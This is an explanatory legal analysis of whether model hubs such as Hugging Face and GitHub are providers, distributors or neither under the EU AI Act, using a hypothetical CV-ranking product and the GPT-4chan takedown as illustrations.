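# Model hubs such as Hugging Face and GitHub under the EU AI Act: provider, distributor or neither

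## What a model hub does, and the roles the AI Act offers

A model hub is a website where people upload trained AI models for others to find, download, adapt and sometimes run. Hugging Face is the largest. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is mainly a site for sharing program code, but AI developers use it too. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. A company's duties under the Act depend on whether it is a provider, importer, distributor or deployer, and the Act has no separate role for model hubs. It is therefore unclear what duties, if any, a hub has when a firm turns a model from the hub into a product that the Act treats as high-risk, such as software for ranking job applicants.

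Much depends on what the hub does with the model, which ranges from keeping a file to running an application.

### From storing files to running models

A hub at least stores files. The main file holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Uploaders often add a model card, a page describing the model and its limits. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, counted 3,030,698 public models on Hugging Face as of 2 September 2026. They found a card for 66.4% of them, but checked only that the file existed, not whether its contents were useful. At the end of February the total was about 2.6 million, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular.

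The same study compares Hugging Face with GitHub. A GitHub repository is essentially an archive of code with an introductory page. A model repository on Hugging Face adds weight files, tags for the task and the software library, and often a way to try the model on the site. GitHub mostly leaves users to run the code themselves after downloading it. That does not always make the Act less relevant to GitHub, since a GitHub repository may contain a complete application, ready to install, while a Hugging Face repository may contain only weights.

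Uploaders on Hugging Face can also gate a model. The hub then blocks downloads until visitors share their contact details and accept the uploader's terms, and the uploader may approve requests one by one.

The hub also runs software, beginning with the try-it widget, which Hugging Face's documentation describes as "allowing anyone to play with the model directly in the browser". A Space is a demonstration app that a user writes and publishes on the platform. Visitors open it in the browser, and unless it is a simple static page, it runs on the platform's servers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted 1,461,709 Spaces. If an app needs a graphics processor, Hugging Face lends it one for as long as the job takes. Developers who want a model inside their own software can use Inference Providers, a service that takes requests from a program and returns the model's output. Partner companies do much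 of the computing for this service.

Finally, a hub may publish its own models, as Hugging Face has done with its SmolLM family of small language models, and in that case it is simply a developer. Outsiders may soon find it harder to tell host from developer, because the chip maker NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder. Huang also called NVIDIA the largest contributor of open models and data to the platform, with more than 500 models.

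For most models, the hub seems to provide only storage. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), which studied how hosted models become public applications, found that 57,414 models, or 2.24% of the total, were linked to at least one Space. The true share is probably higher, because most Spaces do not list the models they use in a form researchers can trace.

### Provider, distributor, deployer

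Article 3 defines these roles. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model. A company is also a provider if it puts a system into service under its own name, including one built for its own use. A company can be a provider whether or not it charges money. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

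A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or an importer, "that makes an AI system available on the Union market" (Springlex, *Article 3 Definitions*). An importer is a company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company from outside the EU.

The Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The first such supply is the "placing on the market" that makes a developer a provider. A hub therefore doesn't fall outside the definition just because its downloads are free. It is more debatable who does the supplying, since the uploader decides to publish the file and the hub delivers it. It is also debatable whether the delivery is commercial when Hugging Face earns its money from subscriptions, company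 plans and computing power.

The two definitions also do not quite match. Both systems and general-purpose models can be made available, but only someone who makes a *system* available is a distributor. In the Act's vocabulary, the model is the trained component and the system is the working product around it, for instance with a user interface, so a file of weights is hard to call a system.

### High-risk status follows the purpose

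The Act's strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform minor or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, and software that ranks applicants on their CVs will ordinarily profile them.

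Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same language model can be used in a recipe app and a hiring tool, but only the hiring tool is high-risk.

Products with many uses are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May, a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost any use would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently. Otherwise, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of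 Justice can settle what the Act means. Providers make the first assessment of their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities.

On a hub, the model card may be the only document that could show a model's purpose, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues could not retrieve a card for about a third of the models on Hugging Face. Of more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and Spaces, only 1,394 referred to the AI Act in a relevant way, mostly in a sentence or two claiming compliance or passing responsibility to the user. A card can state a purpose without naming the Act, so the rest do not necessarily lack one. A few uploaders classified their own work, including one who warned on the card that the system might count as high-risk under Annex III.

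None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III uses, but the EU postponed them that summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The adopted text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, has the same dates as the drafts:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex I

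The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, and employment is among the deferred uses, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. Legislators deferred the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, according to recital 40, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 25, on who becomes a provider further down the chain, is in Section 3, so it is also deferred.

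A system already on the market before the start date for its high-risk rules has to follow them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under recital 39, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. A CV ranker that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes would therefore remain exempt. But if a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not it changes.

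### How a company becomes a provider under Article 25

Products change hands and purposes after their first sale. Article 25(1), which the Omnibus left alone and which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, deals with this by moving the provider's duties. A distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party takes them on if it does one of these things:

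- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The parties can divide the duties differently by contract.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose that the provider had assessed.
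- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets a general office chatbot to scoring applicants could find itself here.

Each of these cases starts from a *system* that somebody has already placed on the market or put into service. A company that builds its own system from bare weights is a provider under Article 3, so Article 25 is not needed to make it one. In May 2026 the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples of all three cases.

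Once the duties move, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help its successor. The Omnibus amended Article 25(2) to specify that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

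Article 25(4) covers suppliers who may never have marketed a system. Anyone who supplies something that goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2024 text covered suppliers of systems, tools, services, components and processes. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list, so a set of weights is now clearly included. There is an exception for open-source components other than general-purpose models. The Omnibus also brought breaches of both paragraphs under Article 99(4), which sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new wording doesn't settle who "supplies" a model that one party uploaded and another party's servers delivered. It would be strange to require a site with three million models to sign a written agreement with every firm that downloads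 one.

A company that adapts a general-purpose model can also become the provider of a model, which is a separate role from the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Fine-tuning a language model on thousands of CVs takes a tiny fraction of that.

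Some uploaders confuse the two regimes. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a model card whose owner claimed that the model was not general-purpose because its training compute fell below a threshold in the Act. The threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, and a model outside the general-purpose rules can still be part of a high-risk system.

### One hiring product, three variants

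Suppose a firm uses something it found on a hub to build software that ranks job applicants, then sells the software to an employer in the EU.

- **Variant A.** The hub stores only the weights of a general language model. The firm downloads them, fine-tunes the model on CVs and adds the interface and the scoring.
- **Variant B.** The hub stores a classifier, and the uploader states in the model card that it ranks CVs. The firm downloads it and builds it into the product.
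- **Variant C.** Somebody has published a CV-ranking Space, which runs on the hub's servers. The firm's software sends the applicants' CVs there and gets a ranking back.

In variant A most of the roles are easy to assign. The firm has developed an AI system and markets it under its own name for a purpose listed in Annex III, so it is the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 it will have to manage the system's risks, document it and put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. The employer uses the system in its business, so it is the deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the results. An employer that built the same tool for itself would be both provider and deployer. The language model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, under rules that have applied since August 2025.

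The hub did not develop the model or the product, put its name on either, or use the product to rank applicants. It delivered the weights the firm needed to build the product, but the hiring system did not exist yet, so the hub could not make it available. It also had no way of knowing that the download was for a hiring system.

Variant B partly removes that excuse, because the purpose is published on the hub's own page. It then matters a great deal whether the classifier is already an AI system or still only a model. If it is a system, its uploader may be the provider of a high-risk one, and the firm takes over that role under Article 25(1) when it sells the classifier under its own name. In variant C there is much less doubt that a system exists. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that some Spaces may well meet the definition, since they take a user's input and return predictions or text.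 In this variant, the ranking happens on the hub's machines.

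## The case that a hub is neither provider nor distributor

GitHub made this case in October 2022, while the Council and Parliament were still negotiating the Act. Its position paper, *EU AI Act* (2022), argued that open-source sharing platforms are not distributors, because they pass on code and models without distributing AI systems "as such". It compared them to logistics companies that carry components from one business to another.

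Most of the argument depends on the claim that a model by itself is not an AI system. GitHub described AI software as a stack of six layers, from training infrastructure to the user interface, with the model as one layer. A model produces nothing until somebody adds software to run it and a way to interact with it, so in GitHub's view a platform that passes on a model cannot be distributing an AI system. GitHub proposed a recital (part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles of an EU law) to keep code and models "incapable of producing outputs directly" out of the definition of an AI system. It also wanted the research exemption to cover the sharing of open-source code and models.

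GitHub also quoted the Commission's 2022 proposal for a new Product Liability Directive, according to which online platforms that merely connect buyers and sellers have a conditional exemption from liability under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online intermediaries. This is weaker support because a platform can be exempt from liability for a sale and still have a role, with duties, under a different law.

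The logistics comparison also works better for some repositories than others. A file of weights is a component, but a GitHub repository can hold every layer of the stack, ready to install. GitHub could answer that carrying finished goods does not make a haulier a distributor. Unlike GitHub, however, a haulier doesn't usually run a searchable public catalogue of the goods it carries.

### From platforms to developers

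In July 2023, GitHub and Hugging Face published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* with the licensing organisation Creative Commons, the think tank Open Future, and EleutherAI and LAION, which release open models and datasets. By then the request was mainly about developers. The paper's second recommendation was to clarify that developers do not come under the Act by building open-source components together and putting them in public repositories. Its five recommendations, which Hugging Face repeated in its post introducing the paper, *AI Policy @🤗: Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*, did not include a rule about the platforms themselves.

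The coalition did endorse recital 12b of the Parliament's draft, which would have helped platforms. As the coalition described it, hosting AI components on an open repository would not count as making them available on the market. The paper also cited other EU laws. The 2019 Copyright Directive exempts open-source development platforms from expectations to filter uploads, and the drafts of the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive exempted public repositories from distributors' duties.

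EleutherAI and the other signatories explained in the paper that a model and its deployment software together "constitute an AI system", and reported that Hugging Face hosted 50,000 demos with their deployment software, alongside 250,000 models. By their own definition, then, the platform was already hosting AI systems in 2023, which is awkward for the hubs. According to the count by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the number of models has since grown about twelvefold and the number of demos, or Spaces, almost thirtyfold, so it has become harder to describe the site as a carrier of components.

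### What reached the final text

The AI Act gives the open-source community several exemptions, but Osborne (2025) warns in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, that they are "not blank cheques".

| Provision | What it exempts | Where the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | AI systems under a free and open-source licence, from the whole Act | High-risk systems, prohibited practices, and systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots |
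| Article 25(4) and recital 89 | Third parties that publish open-source tools, services, processes or components, from the written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system | General-purpose models |
| Articles 53(2) and 54(6), recital 104 | Providers of open-source general-purpose models, from technical documentation and from appointing an EU representative | The copyright policy and the summary of training data remain, and models with systemic risk get no exemption |

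Recital 103 explains who can use these exemptions. It defines AI components broadly enough to include models, as the coalition had also requested. A developer who charges for a component or otherwise monetises it loses the exemptions, but making it available through an open repository "should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation".

That sentence is all that remains of the request about repositories. Under recital 12b of the Parliament's version, hosting a component would not have counted as making it available on the market. The final version only ensures that a developer does not lose an exemption by hosting a component. This does little for a hub, because the Act covers both free and paid supply.

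Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU negotiated over much of the same period as the AI Act, merely hosting software on an open repository is not in itself making it available on the market. A hub can cite this as evidence of how EU legislators think about hosting. An opponent can reply that the legislators could have included a similar sentence in the AI Act but did not. Neither argument is decisive, since a recital in one law does not bind a court interpreting another.

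The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) is of limited use to a hub. It applies to the system, so it benefits anyone who handles that system, including a host. But it excludes high-risk systems, which are the ones the Act's distributor duties concern.

Recital 89 protects third parties who make open-source components accessible to the public, which could describe a hub as well as a developer. The Parliament's draft, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes, instead protected "developers" of these components from duties towards the companies that use them. But the final recital only removes duties to help the downstream provider, so it does not affect whether a hub is a distributor.

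GitHub had more success with its definition of a system. Recital 97 confirms that a model becomes a system only when something else, such as a user interface, is added. The definition of a distributor covers only systems. The recital and this definition are the best textual support for the hubs' position, but they help only where a repository contains a model and no working application.

### What Hugging Face tells developers

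Since the Act passed, Hugging Face has written mostly about its users' duties. Bruna Trevelin, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Yacine Jernite wrote its first guide, the *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024). They explain that duties differ between providers, deployers and distributors, and between models and systems. They concentrate on chatbots and similar systems with transparency duties, and on open-source general-purpose models without systemic risk, which they expect to cover most of what is public on the platform. They tell readers to check what further obligations apply to high-risk systems. Their examples of an AI system include apps hosted on Hugging Face Spaces.

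The second guide, Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), is a joint work with the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation. It comes with an interactive app to help developers find out whether they are the provider of a general-purpose model and, if so, which obligations apply. The written guide works through the problem in this order:

1. **Is the model general-purpose?** Probably, if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess is not, even if its training took ten times as many.
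2. **Does it pose systemic risk?** The Act presumes so above 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can submit evidence to the contrary.
3. **Did the developer place it on the EU market?** This requires a commercial activity, whether or not the model is free.
4. **Is it only for research?** If so, the guide treats it as exempt.
5. **Is it a modification of someone else's model?** The guide applies the Commission's one-third threshold. If nobody has disclosed the original training compute, the comparison is with a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.
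6. **Do the open-source exemptions apply?** The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The weights and the information about the model's architecture and use must be public, and the developer must not monetise it.

Some uploaders may fail the last condition by using Hugging Face's own features. Under the guide, collecting user data as a condition of access rules out the exemption. An uploader who gates a model so that visitors have to share their contact details may therefore lose the exemption, unless the data are used only for purposes such as security.

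On the third question, Hugging Face and its co-authors call the limits of commercial activity a "somewhat open question". They think sharing a model on GitHub or Hugging Face under an open licence, without making money from it, is not automatically commercial. They draw on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Under the guide, whether an activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regular the supplies are and what the supplier intends, and occasional supplies by hobbyists normally don't count. They also cite a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act on software that its makers do not monetise.

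This reasoning helps a hobbyist much more than it helps the host. Hugging Face delivers models continuously and earns its income from services around them, so by the Blue Guide's criteria it looks more commercial than most of its uploaders.

Neither guide gives the platform a role of its own. Both are written for developers and say they are not legal advice, so the omission is not evidence that Hugging Face thinks it has no duties. When the company develops a model itself, it accepts the ordinary consequences, and the second guide offers the training data summary for its SmolLM3 model as an example to follow. Elsewhere it is less careful to describe itself as a carrier of components. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on a draft code of practice, Hugging Face called itself the leading platform for sharing "AI models, systems, and datasets", which is not how GitHub described itself in 2022.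 That language is promotional, though, and a court would care more about what is in the repositories.

### The Commission's repository example

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most direct official statement on hosting. One of their examples of how to identify a model's provider, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, is that if company A develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to a repository that company C hosts, A remains the provider.

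This fits the definition, since C did not develop the model or have it developed. The European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*, so a hub can be fairly confident that the Commission will not treat it as the provider of someone else's general-purpose model.

The example leaves C's own role open. It appears alongside examples about joint development and work for a client, all of which deal with who the *provider* is. This gap hardly matters for a general-purpose model, because the Act has no distributor role for models. If C is not the provider, it has no other role unless it uses the model in a system of its own.

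An AI system, unlike a general-purpose model, can also have a distributor. Suppose A uploads a complete CV-ranking application instead of a model. By the same logic, A is its provider and C is not. But in EU product law, every supply after the first also makes a product available. If A's upload is the first supply, someone could argue that C's thousands of later deliveries make the system available, which is what a distributor does. C would answer that A is the only supplier and that C's servers are the means A uses. The Commission's example fits both descriptions, and the guidelines don't settle the question because they cover only general-purpose models.

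### What an upload makes the uploader

If the hub has no duties under the AI Act, the duties fall on the people who upload models and the companies that build and sell products. Many uploaders are students, academics or volunteers rather than businesses.

The Commission's guidelines appear to put models uploaded to public hubs in scope. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it for the first time to a public hub or repository for direct download in the EU. The law firm adds that the examples must be read together with the Act and the Blue Guide, so the upload still has to be part of a commercial activity.

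Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Position*, develop the objection for researchers. Machine learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, usually on GitHub or Hugging Face. Wernick and Meding argue that doing so can remove the work from the Act's research exemption. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". They read this as protecting use inside a laboratory or by a direct collaborator, but not public release. A research group that publishes a high-risk system could then need risk management, data governance and technical documentation throughout the system's life.

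They reject the reply that academic publishing is not commercial. The Act counts public authorities among possible providers and deployers, and many high-risk uses are in government. If "commercial" excluded public bodies, much of the Act would lose its purpose, so they think the term has to include professional activity generally. That seems too broad. A public authority can be a provider by putting a system into service for its own use, which does not require a commercial activity, so the Act can cover public bodies without a broader definition of "commercial".

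Hugging Face and its co-authors read the research exemption much more broadly. They advise that developers have no additional obligations when they mainly aim to release a general-purpose model as a scientific artefact. Recital 109 gives this reading some support for such models, because it does not extend providers' duties to people who develop models for scientific research. But the article requires research to be the "sole" purpose, and an open licence lets any company use the model commercially. For a high-risk system, Wernick and Meding's narrower reading is closer to the text of the article.

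The open-source exemptions answer part of the objection, but how much depends on what is uploaded. A developer who releases a general-purpose model under an open licence still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, which is a real burden for a volunteer project but far less than the full list of duties. The Act places almost no duties on someone who uploads the weights of a small classifier that is not general-purpose, because the high-risk duties apply to systems and the open licence removes the duty to sign agreements with downstream firms. But if the same person adds an interface, which can take only a few dozen lines of code, and publishes the whole thing as a CV ranker, all the high-risk duties apply when the supply counts as commercial, and Article 2(12) provides no exemption.

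Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers use this gap and publish only weights. GitHub relied on the same distinction for platforms. If weights are not a system, neither the uploader nor the hub has high-risk duties, so the hub's defence also protects the uploader. If a court found that some uploads of weights and code were systems, both could have those duties, the uploader as a provider and the hub as a distributor.

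Wernick and Meding also suggest limiting the model's stated purpose to research. But a licence that permits only research is not an open-source licence under the Commission's guidelines, so a general-purpose model would lose its partial exemption. They think research organisations are an unlikely priority for enforcement, and worry more that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing.

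### Applying the position to the hiring product

The argument that a hub is neither provider nor distributor is easiest to make in Variant A, where a firm builds hiring software from the weights of a general language model. Under the Commission's example, the hub is not the model's provider, and it is not a distributor because weights alone are not an AI system.

The result would be the same even if the repository contained a chat interface and therefore counted as a complete AI system, because the firm gave the software its hiring purpose only after downloading it. The hub could have duties only if the uploader presented the chatbot in a way that made hiring part of its purpose.

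Uncertainty remains about the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the firm and whoever supplies the model. Oddly, Article 53(2) exempts the developer of an open-source general-purpose model from writing documentation for downstream firms, but Article 25(4) still requires the developer to agree with each of them on information and technical help.

If the hub also counted as a supplier, it would face the same demand for an agreement. The better reading is that the hub is not a supplier. The agreement is meant to secure the information and technical access the firm needs to comply, and the hub has little to offer beyond the file and the model card, which the firm already has.

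## The case that a hub is a distributor, or should have duties of its own

The argument that a hub only passes on components fails when a repository holds a complete application. A hub is an intermediary between the people who build systems and the people who use them, and because it runs as a business, even its free downloads may count as commercial supply. The definition of a distributor does not require it to own the product, set its price or choose what to stock. On this reading, someone who uploads a finished CV-ranking application is its provider, and the hub distributes it whenever a visitor downloads a copy.

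### What Article 24 would require

*Article 24* gives distributors duties only for high-risk systems. Once the high-risk rules apply, a distributor will have to:

- check, before supplying the system, that it has a CE marking (the provider's sign that it meets EU requirements), a copy of the declaration of conformity and instructions for use
- check that the provider has given its name and address and has a quality management system, and that any importer has given its own name and address
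- hold the system back if information in its possession gives it reason to think the system doesn't comply
- correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system it has already supplied, or make sure that the provider or another responsible company does so
- warn the provider or importer if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and also warn the authorities at once if it has already supplied the system
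- give the authorities documents on request and cooperate with them

The article also has a rule about storage and transport conditions. The rule fits physical goods better than files, but for a hub it might mean protecting uploads from tampering.

Most of the advance checks concern paperwork. A distributor doesn't have to test whether a CV ranker discriminates, for example. The first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. This may make one check easier, because a hub could ask uploaders of high-risk systems to show that they follow the standard.

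But the hub would first have to find those systems. A missing CE marking alone wouldn't identify them, because most uploads don't need one. Someone would have to work out each system's intended purpose, and Hugging Face hosts millions of models and Spaces, many with little or no description.

### Weights, systems and who supplies them

The Act's definition of a distributor covers only systems, not models. *Article 2* applies the Act to providers who place either a system or a general-purpose model on the market, so the legislators knew how to include models when they wanted to. The narrower definition of a distributor may still be an accident of drafting. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) recount that lawmakers first designed the Act around systems and added a parallel regime for general-purpose models during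 the negotiations. Either way, a court would have to stretch the definition a long way to treat a hub as the distributor of a file of weights.

When a repository holds a system, the dispute is about who supplies it. The Blue Guide connects making a product available with an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or another property right. On a hub, the uploader grants the licence and the hub is not normally a party to it, which suggests the uploader is the supplier. But the hub sends out the copies and can stop at any time.

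Another EU law, the General Product Safety Regulation, suggests that hosting a model does not by itself make a hub its distributor. The regulation, which has applied since December 2024, gives online marketplaces separate duties from those of distributors. If running a marketplace automatically made a company the distributor of everything on it, the legislators would hardly have needed the extra category.

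The distributor reading may also give hubs more duties than its supporters intend. Many uploaders live outside the EU. If the hub, rather than the uploader, is the first to supply an upload in the EU, a hub established there could be an importer and would then have to check that the provider had carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the technical documentation. This matters for Hugging Face, which has bases in the United States and France.

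### The conflict with the Digital Services Act

The AI Act does not affect the liability rules for online intermediaries in Chapter II of the Digital Services Act (DSA), as stated in Article 2(5) and the accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 11*.

Under those rules, a host is not liable for illegal material its users upload as long as it doesn't know about the material, and quickly removes it or blocks access once it finds out. The DSA also requires hosts to let people report illegal content, which is known as notice and action. A notice has to be specific enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Chapter II also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads.

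Gorwa and Veale (2024) applied these rules to hubs in *Moderating model marketplaces*. They studied Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image-generation models, and concluded that hubs fall between the EU's laws on platforms and its law on AI. In their view, the AI Act would not treat hubs as developers or as "users", the Commission's original word for deployers. They wrote that hubs might "ostensibly" be distributors, but that extending that role to online marketplaces would cause a "head-on collision" with the liability rules. A distributor has to check a product before supplying it, while a host can wait until somebody complains. The conflict extends beyond speech because the liability rules also cover products that users offer for sale, as on eBay.

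Gorwa and Veale cited the Commission's 2021 proposal, but their objection also applies to the final Act. It is strongest against the advance checks. To verify the documentation of every high-risk system, a hub would have to examine every upload to find out which ones are high-risk, and that looks very much like general monitoring.

The duties to withhold or withdraw a system are easier to reconcile with the DSA, since they depend on what the distributor has reason to believe. But Article 24 refers to information in the distributor's "possession", which literally includes a model card on a hub's server that no employee has read, while the DSA requires actual knowledge or awareness of something specific. A court could reconcile the two laws by holding a hub only to these duties, and only after a notice, but nothing in Article 24 provides for a distributor with only some of the duties.

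Supporters of the distributor reading can also cite a recital of the *Digital Services Act*, which states that the regulation does not affect requirements in other laws for products and services that people obtain through intermediaries. This certainly means that the seller of an unsafe product can't avoid those requirements by using a platform, but it is less clear that the platform has product duties as well.

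Even as an ordinary host, a hub could lose its DSA liability exemption if it ignored a notice of illegal content. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information relating to products that breach EU law, so a notice about a commercial CV ranker with no CE marking could well qualify. A hub that lost the exemption would be liable only if some other law made it so.

The DSA's heaviest duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, apply only to platforms that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Hugging Face published no comparable figure at the time, but Gorwa and Veale thought it was probably much smaller. They argue that visitor counts measure a hub's influence poorly, because models reach the public through a relatively small number of developers. For example, one CV-ranking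 tool built on a model from Hugging Face could score thousands of applicants who have never visited the site.

Hugging Face seems to accept that it is an intermediary under the DSA. In its content policy, as recorded in May 2026 by ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*, it says that dissatisfied users can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body and promises to take part in good faith. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, users can also contest a platform's rejection of a report of illegal content. Someone who reported a CV ranker without success could therefore take the complaint to one of these bodies.

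### Applying the distributor reading to the hiring product

In variant B, the firm downloads a classifier described in its model card as a tool for ranking CVs. If the repository contains only weights, the hub is not a distributor. If it also contains an interface that accepts a CV and returns a score, there is a reasonable case that the hub is distributing a high-risk system. Anyone who read the card would see the hiring purpose and could check for the CE marking and the declaration of conformity. If they were missing, the hub would have to block downloads until the uploader had made the system comply.

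The hub could do much less about copies already downloaded. If the uploader had gated the repository, there would be a list of people to contact, but otherwise the hub could do little more than post a warning on the page. The hub also wouldn't be responsible for the firm's finished product, because the firm sells it and the hub never makes it available to anyone.

The distributor role fits variant C better, where the CV ranker is a Space running on the hub's servers. The Space is much more clearly a system. Making a system available includes supplying it for use, so it doesn't matter that visitors don't receive a copy. Withdrawal is also practical, because the hub can switch the app off for everyone at once. However, a company running the software may be doing more than distributing it.

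### Removal orders and the GPT-4chan case

Authorities have powers over a hub even if it is not a distributor. The AI Act brings AI systems under the 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation. Gorwa and Veale point out that this regulation lets authorities order takedowns and requires online intermediaries to cooperate in reducing harm. If there is no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk, an authority can require the removal of online content about a product, or a warning beside it. If nobody complies, it can order intermediaries to restrict access to the site or page.

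These powers make it less important how the hub is classified in an emergency. The classification still matters for a hiring tool with missing paperwork and no evidence of serious harm, because only a distributor would have to look for the problem without being asked. The powers concern AI systems, so it is uncertain whether an authority could use them against model weights published on their own.

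Hubs have the technical means to obey such orders. In summer 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The resulting chatbot posted more than 30,000 times on the same board. Kilcher also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser. A graduate student who tested it four times with harmless tweets got a racial slur the first time and an antisemitic conspiracy theory the third.

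Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that the experiment was inappropriate. He said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff then looked for a licence or access gate that would restrict the model to research. They couldn't find one that would work, so they blocked access completely.

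Hugging Face could therefore put warnings on a model, disable its demo or stop downloads, which are roughly the tools a distributor would need to withhold or withdraw a system. But it acted because of a public scandal about one model, so the case doesn't show that a hub could find an obscure CV ranker that nobody had complained about.

Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a hub might act against a model: what its developer intends it for, how people have misused it, and what it could be used for. They think intended use is the easiest for hubs to judge. This supports the argument that a hub is a distributor, since a system's intended purpose also determines whether it is high-risk under Annex III.

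However, hubs would mostly depend on uploaders to state that purpose honestly. In 2023, Civitai promised that a human moderator would review new images from models labelled as representing a real person or a minor, but the check seemed to depend on uploaders adding the label, and those with something to hide had little reason to add it. A "high-risk system" checkbox would have the same weakness. Many uploaders might also leave it blank because they didn't know the answer.

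### Should hubs have a role of their own?

The EU faced a similar question in the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of software and connected devices. One of the act's recitals protects open repositories that merely host software, but it allows for a host to be a distributor if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. If the AI Act is read the same way, a volunteer-run archive has a stronger argument that it is not a distributor than a company that earns money around its repository does.

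The Cyber Resilience Act also created a lighter role for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support the development of software without being its manufacturer. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but they can't be fined under the Act. The role is a precedent for giving an unusual participant in the supply chain a few duties it can perform, although it is not meant for hubs.

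Gorwa and Veale similarly suggest that the AI Act or a later law could set standards for how hubs handle complaints, treat uploaders fairly and report on their decisions. They also propose templates for "evidence packs", which would specify what a complainant has to show about a model's capabilities or misuse before the hub acts. These would help because a moderator usually can't tell what a model does by looking at the file. For a high-risk system, a pack could be fairly simple: the page where the uploader states the purpose, proof that the repository contains a working system, and a list of the missing documents.

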